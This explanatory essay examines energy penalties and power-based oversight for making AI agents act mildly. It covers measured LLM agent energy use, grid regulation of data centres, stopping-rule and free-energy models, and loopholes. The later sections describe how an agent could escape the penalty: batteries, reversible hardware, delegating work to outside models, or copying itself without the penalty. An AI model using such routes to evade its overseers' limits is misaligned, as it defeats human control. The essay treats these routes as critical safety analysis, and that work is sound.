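The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the large batch. A maths problem that the model solved alone already used 32 times as much per token as the batch, so working as an agent added only about a further factor of two. The agent has to process a growing history of its work, so later turns tend to take more time and energy. The server also keeps drawing power while the agent's tools run. Nearly half of the tool calls were shell commands, which often ran tests or started other programs.

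A power meter's reading for an agent combines the energy used for deliberation and for action, as Kinniment expected any real energy penalty to do. The energy used to run a test counts the same as the energy used to decide which test to run.

A power meter's reading also includes the energy used in failed attempts. In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026), coding agents using a model with 16-bit numbers made 48 attempts at software problems. The median attempt took 31.5 turns, ten attempts reached the limit of 250, and only six produced a fix that passed the checks. The study divides the total energy by the number of successes, so the energy per success is eight times the average energy per attempt.

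### Precision, memory, clock speed and temperature

Using numbers with fewer bits sometimes increases energy use on a real machine, although it should reduce it. Chung, Wu and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at different batch sizes.

| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
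| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The 8-bit versions need extra steps to convert numbers between formats. In a small batch, these steps outweigh the savings, and the GPU's fast 8-bit circuits spend much of their time waiting for data.

Available memory can affect the energy used per token more than the arithmetic does. On one H100 GPU, the model GPT OSS 120B left so little free memory that the server could handle only 64 requests at once. With two H100s, the server could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68% even though the server was powering a second GPU.

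Lowering the clock speed can reduce the energy used per operation, but if the job then takes longer, the rest of the server uses more energy. Luo and colleagues limited the power of each GPU while the model solved maths problems one at a time. With limits between 400 and 600 watts, the speed stayed at about 48 tokens per second, because the GPUs were mostly waiting for memory. At 300 watts, the GPUs lowered their clock speed, the output speed fell to about a third, and the energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. When the model handled several chat requests at once, however, 300 watts gave the lowest energy per token of all the limits they tried.

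Temperature also changes the reading. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, so the same computation takes somewhat more energy on a hot chip. The fans also have to work harder, and in Luo and colleagues' server they drew an estimated 133 watts, almost a tenth of the total. If a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, with the effects just described.

### What an outsider can learn from a site's power

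Someone outside a data centre may know only how much electricity the whole site draws. From that, they can tell whether the site is running and set a rough upper limit on how much it computes. Suppose a site uses 864 billion joules in a day by drawing a steady 10 megawatts, all of it for servers like the one that Luo and colleagues tested. The servers would generate about 940 billion tokens if they handled large batches of chat, but only about 15 billion if each ran a single coding agent.

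The power level isn't enough to tell which of these the site is doing. When Luo and colleagues raised the number of chat requests from 1 to 16 per second, the server's output almost quadrupled, but its power draw rose only 16%, from 1,185 to 1,375 watts. The same server drew even more power when it solved a single maths problem.

Changes in power over time can also show when a model is writing and when it is waiting for a tool. In the agent experiment, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model wrote and about 150 watts while a tool ran. Power draw also depends on the type of model. Chung, Liu and colleagues found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium pushed GPUs close to their maximum power, while the text generator Llama 3.1 70B stayed far below it on the same hardware.

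Litowitz and colleagues describe training a model as an intense burst lasting weeks or months, and serving it to users as a continuous flow of small requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, which can make the whole site's power use rise and fall.

These clues are promising, but the measurements don't show how often an outsider would classify a site correctly. Luo and colleagues knew what their server was doing at every moment and did not test whether someone could work this out from the power trace alone. Neither Chung, Liu and colleagues nor Litowitz and colleagues tested a method for telling training from serving.

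### Electricity supply as a means of oversight

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed using the electricity system to oversee AI. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move, and it usually needs permission to connect to the grid. A regulator could require the operator to declare, before connection, whether the site will train or serve the most advanced models, who its main customers are, and how to shut it down in an emergency.

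Independent auditors would check these claims. As an incentive, operators that complied could get a faster connection or more power. Once the site was running, its operator would have to report large changes in power use or customers. In an emergency, the government could order the site to reduce its power or switch off, which would cap the energy available to everything running there.

Parts of such a system already exist, though they were not designed to address dangerous AI. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has a separate electricity rate for blockchain computing. In the European Union, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy performance every year. Ireland requires large new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. An AI regulator could not learn most of what it would want to know from a meter reading.

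Supporters of monitoring AI through the power grid present it as an additional layer of protection alongside rules for chips, models and companies. It would work best for large, concentrated sites and much less well for AI that needs little power or gets it from outside the grid. Grid operators have no expertise in judging AI models, so another authority would have to decide which sites were dangerous. Switching off a site could also do harm, because the same building may run services for hospitals and banks. The site's operator would therefore have to record in advance which of its computing can safely stop.

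## How a price on thinking changes what an agent chooses

An agent that is penalised for using energy examines another plan only if it expects the improvement to be worth the energy. The penalty therefore works through the agent's own choices, unlike switching off a data centre.

### When to stop looking

Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* works this out for a simple case. A slot machine prints a random number between 0 and 1 on a ticket each time the player pays. She can buy as many tickets as she likes and then cashes in the highest one. Each ticket stands for a plan, its number for the plan's value, and its price, c, for the cost of examining one more plan.

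Suppose the best plan so far has the value b. Another plan helps only if its value v is higher than b, and then the gain is v − b. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so

expected gain = ∫ (v − b) dv, from b to 1, = (1 − b)²/2

The agent should stop when this is less than c, which means when

b > 1 − √(2c)

Looking further ahead doesn't change the rule. The best value so far never falls, so a later plan can't have a higher expected gain than the next one. The table shows the rule for c = 0.02.

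| Best value so far | Expected gain from one more plan | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Continue |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | Continue |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | Stop |

Each new plan has a probability of √(2c) of beating the threshold, so the agent examines 1/√(2c) plans on average, or five when c = 0.02. In that case, the plan it accepts has an average value of 0.9, and the search subtracts 0.1 on average, leaving a net value of 0.8. If c is above 0.5, even the first plan isn't worth examining.

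This agent maximizes value minus cost, but it behaves like a satisficer that accepts any plan worth more than 0.8. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, it would lose net value by raising its threshold, so Kinniment suggests its mildness might last even if it could redesign itself. She also argues that mildness could make the agent less likely to find a way around the penalty.

The model assumes that every plan has the same cost to examine, and that the agent knows how the values are distributed and can't carry out a plan it hasn't examined. A real agent would have to estimate whether more thought is worthwhile, which also takes thought.

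### The same price on a more efficient chip

If examining a plan takes e joules and the penalty is λ per joule, as in U = u − λE, then the penalty for each plan examined is c = λe. Suppose λ is 0.002 and the agent's hardware becomes 100 times as efficient.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per plan | 10 J | 0.1 J |
| Cost per plan, c | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Stopping threshold | 0.8 | 0.98 |
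| Average number of plans examined | 5 | 50 |
| Average energy used | 50 J | 5 J |

If chips become 100 times as efficient, the agent deliberates ten times as much and insists on a better plan, while using a tenth of the energy. An overseer who measured only energy use might conclude that the agent had become milder. Epoch AI estimates that chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, and at that rate a 100-fold gain would take about 14 years.

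To keep the average at five plans, the designer would have to raise λ a hundredfold, to 0.2 per joule. An energy cap would have to be cut by the same factor. An agent with no penalty and a cap of 50 joules could examine five plans on the old hardware and 500 on the new. The best of five random plans is worth 0.83 on average, and the best of 500 0.998.

A penalty on steps instead of joules would not weaken as chips became more energy-efficient. Kinniment mentions Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, a method in which a neural network outputs, at each step, the probability that it will continue computing. Training penalizes the network for the time it takes, so it learns to stop early when more computation would add little.

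The fall in energy use also depends on how the plans' values are distributed. The same stopping rule works for other distributions, with the agent stopping when the expected gain is less than c. The table compares three cases with the same λ and the same hardware improvement.

| Chance that a plan is worth more than x | Plans examined, old → new | Energy used, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x, up to a maximum of 1 | 5 → 50 | 50 J → 5 J |
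| e⁻ˣ, with no maximum | 50 → 5,000 | 500 J → 500 J |
| 1/x² for x above 1, with no maximum | 2,500 → 25 million | 25,000 J → 2.5 million J |

In the second case, the agent examines 100 times as many plans, and its energy use stays the same. In the third, extremely valuable plans are rare but worth looking for, so the agent uses 100 times as much energy on the efficient hardware as on the old. A bounded goal, such as painting one car pink, rules out the last two cases, because no plan can be worth more than 1. An overseer could not tell how much the agent's deliberation had changed after an upgrade from the fall, rise or lack of change in energy use alone.

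### When acting also uses energy

In Kinniment's model, the penalty applies only to searching for a plan. If it also applies to carrying out the plan, as she expects in practice, it changes which plans the agent prefers as well as how long the agent searches.

Suppose an agent has already found two plans and is still penalised 0.002 per joule. The first is worth 0.95 and takes 100 joules to carry out, and the second is worth 0.85 and takes 10 joules. After the penalty they are worth 0.75 and 0.83, so the agent chooses the second plan, although it was worth less before the penalty. A designer who raised λ to shorten the search would also push the agent further towards plans that take less energy to carry out, and could not adjust the two effects separately. Kinniment suggests building systems in which all plans take about the same computation to carry out, though the penalty might still favour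 simple plans because they are easier to evaluate.

A penalty on computation could also lead an agent to stop working altogether. Kinniment imagines an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly hard puzzles and may go back to check its answers. Once the agent is confident enough, the penalty for further checking outweighs the benefit, so it should use as little computation as possible, perhaps by turning itself off. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, the best amount of computation is zero, and the agent gives up as soon as it realizes this.

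### Charging for a change in probabilities

Ortega and Braun used a different kind of cost, which doesn't require counting plans or joules. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent by the probability that it will choose each option. Before it deliberates, the probabilities are p₀. Deliberation changes them to p. The agent chooses p to maximize

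Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) × D(p‖p₀)

U(x) is the value of option x, and D(p‖p₀) = Σ p ln(p/p₀) is the relative entropy, the measure of difference also used in the formula for mismatch cost. It is zero if deliberation leaves the probabilities unchanged, and grows as the agent settles on options it was unlikely to choose at first. A higher β reduces the penalty for such changes, so a high β describes an agent with plenty of resources.

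Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down the options: it depends only on probability, it is higher for less likely outcomes, and it is the same whether the agent narrows the options in one stage or several. Going from 1,000 equally likely options to 10 and then to 1 must therefore cost as much as going straight to 1. A logarithm meets this requirement because ln 100 + ln 10 = ln 1,000, and it is the only function that satisfies all three assumptions.

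The best p has a simple form:

p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) e^(βU(x))

To see why, rearrange this formula to give U(x) = (1/β) × [ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z]. Putting that into the quantity the agent maximizes turns it into

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) × D(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the agent does best by choosing p = p*.

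Suppose an agent has three options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and starts out equally likely to choose any of them. The table shows its choices at two values of β.

| | Before deliberation | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the option worth 1 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Chance of choosing the option worth 0.5 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| Chance of choosing the option worth 0 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.005% |
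| Average value | 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.997 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.38 bits | 1.53 bits |
| Value minus cost | 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.891 |

As β rises without limit, the agent always picks the best option. As β falls to zero, it keeps its original probabilities.

### How the model relates to search

Solving this maximization problem explicitly would be harder for an agent than finding the best option. Ortega and Braun avoid this paradox by supposing that the agent doesn't know its constraints. It draws options at random until its resources run out, then chooses the best one it has drawn. An outside observer can then describe its choices with the formula for p*, where β corresponds roughly to the number of draws.

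In the example with three options, the agent would pick the best one 55.6% of the time after two random draws and 98.3% of the time after ten. The formula gives similar probabilities, 66.5% for β = 2 and 99.3% for β = 10, but the resemblance depends on the scale of the values. If the three options were worth 10, 5 and 0, the agent would pick the best one more than 99.99% of the time under the formula with β = 2, but still only 55.6% of the time after two draws. Ortega and Braun prove that the two sets of probabilities become very close as β and the number of draws grow together, but by then the agent nearly always picks the best option under either method.

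They also attach a price to the draws, as Kinniment does. In their example, an urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, most of them near 5. If each draw costs 0.02, the best number of draws to commit to in advance is about 35, because beyond that the expected improvement from another draw is less than its price.

### Is this a thermodynamic cost?

The title of the 2012 paper suggests that the cost in the formula is physical. Ortega and Braun support this with the example of a molecule in a box, which they had also used in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. Squeezing the molecule into a fraction p of the box takes −kT ln p of work, which is proportional to the information gained about its position.

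The 2012 paper extends the argument to a coin, a door and a train. It claims that setting any of them to a chosen state takes work proportional to −ln p, where p is the chance that it was already in that state, with a larger constant of proportionality for a train than for a molecule. The logarithm fits a molecule, which exerts more pressure as its space shrinks, but it doesn't fit a train. A train that has to face north only needs turning if it faces south, so the average work is proportional to 1 − p. When p falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000, this average about doubles, while −ln p grows about tenfold.

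A computer that searches for an answer is even less like the molecule. Suppose an agent starts with no preference among 1,000 options and ends up certain of one. The relative entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether the agent finds the answer in a table in one microsecond or searches for a year. On a 300-watt chip, the lookup uses 0.0003 joules and the search uses 9.5 billion joules. If the agent searched for a year and ended up with the probabilities it started with, the relative entropy would be zero.

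Relative entropy does grow with effort if the agent always searches the same way. Suppose it examines n plans with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and takes the best. The relative entropy of its choice with respect to a random pick is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which the table gives in bits.

| Plans examined | Energy at 10 joules per plan | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 J | 1.2 bits |
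| 50 | 500 J | 4.2 bits |
| 500 | 5,000 J | 7.5 bits |
| 5,000 | 50,000 J | 10.8 bits |

Searching ten times as many plans adds about three bits. With a price per bit, going from 500 plans to 5,000 would therefore cost about as much as going from 5 to 50, although the larger step takes 100 times as much extra energy.

The minimum energy for making the choice depends on the starting state of the memory that will hold it, so relative entropy doesn't always give that minimum. For the molecule, the minimum work is kT times the relative entropy because the molecule starts out spread through the whole box. If the memory starts out random in the same way, setting it to one of 1,000 values takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. But if the memory starts out blank and the agent keeps the problem, the agent can write down its choice reversibly, with no minimum energy.

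The cost could still be useful for mild optimization because, regardless of energy use, it discourages the agent from choosing plans that were very unlikely at first. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 0.9 and an extreme one is worth 1, and the agent's initial chance of choosing the extreme plan is one in 1,000. With β = 10, deliberation raises that chance only to about 0.3%. The extreme plan becomes the more likely choice only when β is above 69. This protection depends on the initial probabilities, so it would do little to restrain an agent that started out inclined towards extreme plans.

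### Two other meanings of free energy

In physics, the free energy of a system at a fixed temperature is

F = E − TS

where E is its energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. It limits how much work the system can supply, and its unit is the joule. Ortega and Braun's formula has a similar shape, with value in place of energy and 1/β in place of temperature, so researchers call it a free energy too.

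Gottwald and Braun's *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* distinguishes two uses of the term "free energy" in theories of the mind. Ortega and Braun's formula is an example of what they call free energy from constraints, which trades off value against uncertainty. The other kind, variational free energy, measures how far a set of beliefs is from the right answer to an inference problem. Gottwald and Braun say that both are only "vaguely inspired by the physical original".

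Suppose a farmer thinks her soil is equally likely to be good or bad. Good soil gives a good harvest 80% of the time and bad soil 20% of the time. After a good harvest, the joint probabilities are 0.4 for good soil and 0.1 for bad. The variational free energy of a belief q is

F(q) = q(good) × ln(q(good)/0.4) + q(bad) × ln(q(bad)/0.1)

If she still thinks both are equally likely, F is 0.92. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when she thinks the soil is 80% likely to be good, which is the correct answer by Bayes' rule. These numbers are not in units of energy, and they are the same whether she works it out on paper or with a supercomputer.

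Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that relative entropy, like any cost of deliberation that depends only on the initial and final probabilities, ignores the process in between. They think it can represent a single resource, such as processing time, if nothing else varies. When time, memory and power all vary, deciding how an agent should weigh them requires further assumptions about the process. Ortega and Braun had likewise left to future work the question of how their cost relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

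Vocabulary borrowed from thermodynamics can make it hard to notice that a calculation is not about heat. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2013) calculates the "dissipated utility" of an agent whose choices lag one step behind a changing world. In one simulation, the agent chooses between two actions, with equal probabilities at first. The value of one action then falls by 2 and that of the other rises by 5. With β = 1, the paper's formula gives a loss of 2.8 if the change comes all at once, and 0.5 if it comes in four equal steps and the agent adjusts after each one. A piston likewise wastes less work when it moves slowly, but the agent's loss is the value it misses by making outdated choices, and the calculation does not measure heat.

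### Putting fuel back into the theory

Variational free energy is central to active inference, a theory that describes organisms and other agents as acting to make their observations match their predictions and preferences. In *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024) point out that simulations of these agents usually ignore the energy the agents use. They cite a 2013 argument by Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston that better predictions also save physical energy, because an agent doesn't have to make energy-intensive changes to its internal state when it receives data it expects. But Fields and colleagues think that a theory concerned only with variational free energy can't easily show how a shortage of fuel affects attention and planning.

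They therefore give physical energy its own formula. In simplified notation, it is

energy = f(n) × a × kT

Here n is the number of bits at the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The parameter a measures how inefficient the hardware is and is at least ln 2. The function f(n) depends on how much of the computation is irreversible. It equals n if every step before the final output is reversible, and is larger otherwise.

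Suppose an agent acts by setting 1,000 bits in its surroundings. With ideal hardware at 300 kelvin and a reversible computation, the formula gives an energy of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If the agent irreversibly changes a billion bits to reach the same output, the energy is 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules, a million times as much. Unlike relative entropy, this measure depends on how the agent reaches its decision. But it doesn't measure deliberation, because an agent could examine a billion plans reversibly without changing f(n).

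The figures for actual chips don't fit Fields and colleagues' description of contemporary semiconductors as approaching the Landauer limit. For today's computers, an accurate value of *a* would have to be very large.

Their paper also describes how an energy shortage could control what an agent thinks about. If an agent can't run all its parts at once, one component has to distribute energy among the others. They argue that this component should receive information about the outside world only through the parts it supplies, so that it doesn't compete with them. It can then learn only how its allocations affect the future energy supply, so it will favour activities that maintain that supply. On this account, an agent that depends on limited fuel has a reason to look for more. The penalty in U = u − λE doesn't provide that reason by itself, because it subtracts value for every joule used, however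 many are available.

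## Where energy limits fail to limit thinking

An energy penalty gives an agent a reason to look for computation that the penalty doesn't count, though not to look for more fuel. Most proposals for limiting an AI's energy come from online AI safety forums, where readers have raised several objections.

### Proposals for limiting energy

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, once asked readers of the forum LessWrong what would be safe to ask an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. In the thread, *safe questions to ask an oracle*, readers worried that an oracle might turn the planet into computing hardware to answer something trivial. One imagined an oracle that responds to "What is 1 + 1?" by using every resource it can get to look for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. One suggestion was to begin each question with "Consuming no more than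 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)".

A hundred kilowatt-hours is 360 million joules, roughly the energy in eleven litres of petrol. A language model that uses 1.8 joules per token could write 200 million tokens with that energy.

Unlike an energy cap, this limit is part of the instruction, so the oracle has to interpret and obey it. A reader objected that the oracle would have to check that it had stayed within the limit, then check that the first check had stayed within it, and so on. Another replied that an upper bound is easy to calculate beforehand for many search methods. If a program examines at most a million plans and uses at most 10 joules on each, it can't use more than 10 million joules on them, so nobody has to check afterwards.

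Other proposals make energy part of the agent's objective. Engineers often regularize neural networks by penalizing large parameters, which discourages the networks from memorizing their training examples. Some people would regularize an agent's goals similarly, by subtracting value for the computation or energy it uses. They point out that if the penalty is too high, the agent does nothing, which is a safe way to fail. A broader version penalizes the agent for all the energy use or entropy that its actions add to the world.

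In *Laziness in AI*, a forum discussion about making AI systems averse to hard work, a commenter suggests predicting how many joules it would take to reach each goal the AI considers. An AI that values smiles could speak kindly to everyone or wire their facial muscles into a permanent smile. The wiring would take far more energy, so a lazy AI might prefer kind words. The commenter also suggests penalizing the computation used in planning, because people could understand simple plans more easily, but doesn't expect laziness alone to come close to making an AI safe.

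### Moving to cheaper hardware

How much thinking 100 kilowatt-hours allows depends on the hardware. Takahashi and Hayashi put the human brain's power use at about 20 watts, so this much energy would run a brain for 5,000 hours. An oracle as efficient as a brain could therefore think about a single question for almost seven months.

An agent running on a nearly ideal reversible computer could use Bennett's method of uncomputing to deliberate for as long as it liked while keeping its energy penalty close to zero.

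Supporters of energy penalties reply that inventing and building such a computer would take a lot of energy, which would also be penalized. If this takes a trillion joules and the computer then saves 1,000 joules per task, the agent would have to do a billion tasks to recover the energy. An agent that only has to paint one car pink, with a penalty of one millionth per joule, would never use more than a million joules on the whole job, so it would have no reason to build the computer.

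Spending a lot of energy on thinking could make sense for an agent with a very large goal, such as making a trillion paperclips, because the thinking could save energy on every later task. Supporters of energy limits would therefore also have the agent discount the future. If each task saves 1,000 joules and counts 1% less than the one before, the savings from all future tasks are worth at most 100,000 joules today, even if the agent expects to work forever.

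*Laziness in AI* proposes a much steeper discount. At any time, half of the AI's remaining reward depends on not working too hard in the next hour. After a day of good behaviour, less than a ten-millionth of the original reward remains to be earned, so the AI has little reason to invest in hardware that would start saving energy tomorrow. But it also has little reason to avoid damage that would appear tomorrow, and it would be useless for long projects.

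These replies assume that the agent has to develop the hardware itself. Once a company sells reversible chips, the energy used to invent them doesn't count toward the agent's energy use. Small goals and discounting may deter an agent from developing new hardware, but the designer would still have to raise the penalty whenever someone upgraded the agent's hardware.

### Blank memory and charged batteries

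An agent can also seem to think cheaply because it receives resources that someone else used energy to prepare. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this for blank memory in their Proposition 1, which works as follows:

1. A memory of n bits enters the accounting boundary with every bit set to 0. Nobody charges the agent for preparing it.
2. The agent goes through n bits of data. Wherever a data bit is 1, it flips the matching memory bit, and wherever it is 0, it leaves the memory bit alone.
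3. The memory now holds a copy of the data. If the data are 1011, for example, the memory goes from 0000 to 1011.

Repeating the flips would return the memory to 0000, so the agent has erased nothing. If it works slowly enough, it can gain up to n bits while keeping the metered heat below any limit, however small.

Takahashi and Hayashi's remedy is to count the energy used to prepare and maintain the agent's blank memory as part of the agent's total. They also note that the heat approaches zero only if the time grows without limit, and recommend reporting bits per second along with bits per joule.

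The uncounted energy is tiny. The minimum energy needed to clear a terabyte of random data at 300 kelvin is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, too little for a computer's power meter to detect. On today's hardware, an agent therefore couldn't practically use blank memory to escape an energy penalty.

Other prepared resources take much more energy to make. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training Pythia 1B, a small language model with a billion parameters, took 7.3 billion joules. That is about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, 20 times the oracle's allowance, but an account that started with the first question would omit it. They recommend reporting a share of the training energy as a separate item. That share is 7.3 joules per answer if the model gives a billion answers, and 7.3 million joules per answer if it gives a thousand.

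A battery can hide energy too. Takahashi and Hayashi use this balance:

energy supplied = heat + change in internal energy + work exported + change in stored energy

Suppose an overseer reads the meter at the wall socket only while the agent is working on a task. If the agent charges a one-kilowatt-hour battery beforehand and then runs on it, the meter reads zero during the task, even though the computer uses 3.6 million joules from the battery and releases them as heat. The overseer can correct this by checking the battery before and after the task, but has to know about every battery, spring and capacitor the agent can use.

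A reader of Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests penalizing the use of negentropy instead, and thinks this would make the system "genuinely bounded". Negentropy is how far a system's entropy is below its maximum. Both a charged battery and blank memory supply it, so a single penalty could cover both. At 300 kelvin, turning 1,000 joules from a battery into heat uses up 3.3 joules per kelvin of negentropy, while filling a terabyte of blank memory with random data uses up 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per kelvin.

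Accounting for negentropy would be more complete, but it wouldn't limit how much an agent can think. An ideal reversible computer uses no negentropy for its steps, so an agent with a fixed allowance of negentropy could still compare any number of plans.

A penalty on negentropy use would also need a rule for which systems to count. While the original data in Proposition 1 remain unchanged, the agent can blank its memory again by repeating the flips, so it has used the blank bits only temporarily. If the data change, it can no longer do this. The right penalty for the copy therefore depends on what happens to the data, which the agent may not control.

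Making the boundary as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the thread about oracles, one reader pointed out that energy can't be created or destroyed and tends to spread in every direction, which makes it hard to define what counts as "consumed". An oracle might count the Sun as part of its power supply. If its answer persuaded someone to go on a long drive, the petrol alone could exceed 100 kilowatt-hours. The reader concluded that every simple rule either has an obvious loophole or counts a large part of all the energy in the AI's future as its consumption, which would be a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

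### Getting another system to do the thinking

If the penalty covers only the agent's own computer, the agent can avoid most of it by sending its work elsewhere. Luo and colleagues' coding agent used almost three million joules on an average software problem. If it sent the problem to a model in another company's data centre, its own server would need energy only to send the request and process the reply. The penalty would fall, even if the other model spent longer thinking about the problem.

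Arbital compares this to a clever, lazy person who builds an AI to do the work because that takes less effort. It therefore says that any optimization by systems the agent creates should count against the agent. An agent required to be mild to a certain degree could then build a second agent only if that one was just as mild. However, it is hard to say what counts as creating an optimizer. Even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a target, and an agent could add many such devices without building a complete second agent.

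*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post that proposes a penalty on computing power, discusses a similar escape. In its example, an AI tries to minimize the time it takes to find a plan with a 90% chance of collecting 10,080 paperclips. The writer worries that the AI might output a copy of its own source code with the penalty removed.

An AI that tried to get around an energy limit by running a copy of itself would have to obtain a computer for the copy and make the copy care about paperclips. Designers could also penalize long plans, which would rule out a long program, or deny the AI access to its source code. These obstacles matter less if a suitable model is already available as a service, because the AI then doesn't need its own source code and its plan can be as short as "ask the other model".

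The design in the post also leaves out much of the energy used in deliberation. It counts the energy the main AI uses to come up with plans, but not the energy a second AI, which has unlimited resources, uses to predict whether each plan would succeed. In a reply to a commenter, the writer says the second AI isn't essential, because the main AI could estimate the chances itself.

Some supporters of compute penalties would run the agent on a sealed computer. Any helper program the agent started there would use the same power supply, so the helper's energy use would count toward the agent's total. The agent could still delegate computation to people or machines outside if they acted on its answers.

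A designer could try to penalize the agent for all the thinking it causes, wherever it happens. Kinniment expects this to be very difficult, because the agent should be responsible for the thinking of any successors it builds but not for all future human thinking. An operator's brain uses about 72,000 joules in an hour. If the penalty were one millionth per joule, an agent would lose 0.072 by asking its operator to think about a question for an hour, which would give it a reason to consult people less.

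### Can a flawed penalty protect itself?

Kinniment accepts that any real penalty will have loopholes, but argues that even a flawed penalty may make the agent less likely to find them. Before the agent delegates anything, the penalty still applies to its own thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If there are many good ordinary plans and few that delegate, it will probably choose an ordinary one.

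The stopping model from her post can show how large this effect might be. Suppose one plan in 1,000 delegates the thinking, and such a plan is better than any ordinary one. The agent examines plans at random and doesn't know it can delegate until it finds such a plan.

| Cost of examining a plan | Value at which the agent stops | Chance that it chooses to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
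| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 4.8% |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 33% |

Deducting more for thinking keeps the penalty effective in this example. But if hardware becomes 100 times as efficient, the deduction falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the agent becomes almost ten times as likely to delegate.

The protection could disappear if the agent knew about the loophole in advance. It would have to examine 1,000 plans on average to find one that delegates. If delegating would then eliminate the energy it used to examine plans, the agent would save energy by looking for the loophole first whenever it expected to examine more than 1,000 plans in future tasks, or just over 200 tasks at five plans each. Doubling the energy used per plan would not change this threshold, because it would double both the energy needed to find the loophole and the energy saved on each future plan.

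Another weakness, Kinniment points out, is that an agent that escapes the penalty also loses its reason to be mild, so a single escape is enough to turn it back into a maximizer. If the chance of escape is 0.5% at every step, the chance of at least one escape is 39% after 100 steps and 99.3% after 1,000. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 steps would require a chance of about one in 100,000 per step. Kinniment concludes that the designer would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps, or some other technique to keep the agent mild.

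She also warns that the change could be sudden. A partial escape lets the agent think more for the same penalty, so it searches harder and becomes more likely to find the next loophole. A small change in the penalty could therefore turn a mild agent into one that maximizes.

A commenter in *Laziness in AI* raises a similar problem with harmful actions. Suppose an AI is building a bomb that takes ten steps, and each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step. If the AI keeps acting, it will eventually finish the bomb, after 10,000 actions on average.

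### One meter for thinking and acting

Even without any loopholes, a charge for energy applies to much more than thinking. Lifting a load takes energy equal to its mass times the strength of gravity times the height. For a tonne and ten metres, this is

1,000 × 9.81 × 10 = 98,100 joules

A real crane would use more because of friction and motor losses. The table compares the ideal figure with measurements of language models by Elsworth and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues.

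| Activity | Kilojoules |
|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini, May 2025 | 0.86 |
| Answer of 1,000 tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, in a large batch | 0.92 |
| The same answer, one request at a time | 30 |
| Lifting a tonne by ten metres | 98 |
| Maths competition problem, with reasoning | 313 |
| Software problem solved by a coding agent | 2,989 |

A robot could lift a tonne by ten metres with 98 kilojoules, the energy that Gemini used for about 114 median prompts. An overseer who knew only that an agent had used that much energy could not tell whether it had thought a lot or moved something heavy.

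This also makes it hard to choose λ, the penalty per joule. Suppose an agent controls a crane, and lifting the load is worth 1. The designer wants the penalty for 1,000 joules of thinking to be 0.01, so she sets λ to 0.00001. The lift itself uses 98,000 joules, which adds a penalty of 0.98. If the agent used more than about 2,000 joules to think about the lift, it would do better to leave the load on the ground.

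One remedy is to meter the computer and the motors separately. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the energy for computation, sensing, communication and movement separately, alongside the total. A designer could then limit only the energy used for computation. But a crane's computer also keeps the load steady, and a meter on it can't separate the energy used for that from the energy used to choose the plan.

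Penalizing only computation could also encourage the agent to try things out instead of thinking about them. For example, it might put a heavy box on a shelf to see whether the shelf holds, rather than calculate the shelf's strength. Near people, this might be more dangerous than letting the agent think.

### A reason to put out the stars

A penalty on all the energy or entropy released in the world could give an agent much stranger incentives. Stars produce enormous amounts of entropy, and the Sun alone gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second. If an agent lost one millionth of the value of a pink car for every joule released anywhere, preventing one second of sunshine would be worth 3.8 × 10²⁰ pink cars to it. Critics have pointed out, half-jokingly, that a penalty high enough to stop an AI from doing harm would also make it abandon its task and rush to turn off the stars.

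Penalizing an agent for the whole world's energy use doesn't fail safely. A very high penalty of this kind gives the agent a stronger incentive to interfere, whereas a very high penalty on only its own energy use makes it do nothing.

The obvious repair is to charge only for increases:

penalty = λ × the larger of 0 and (E − E₀)

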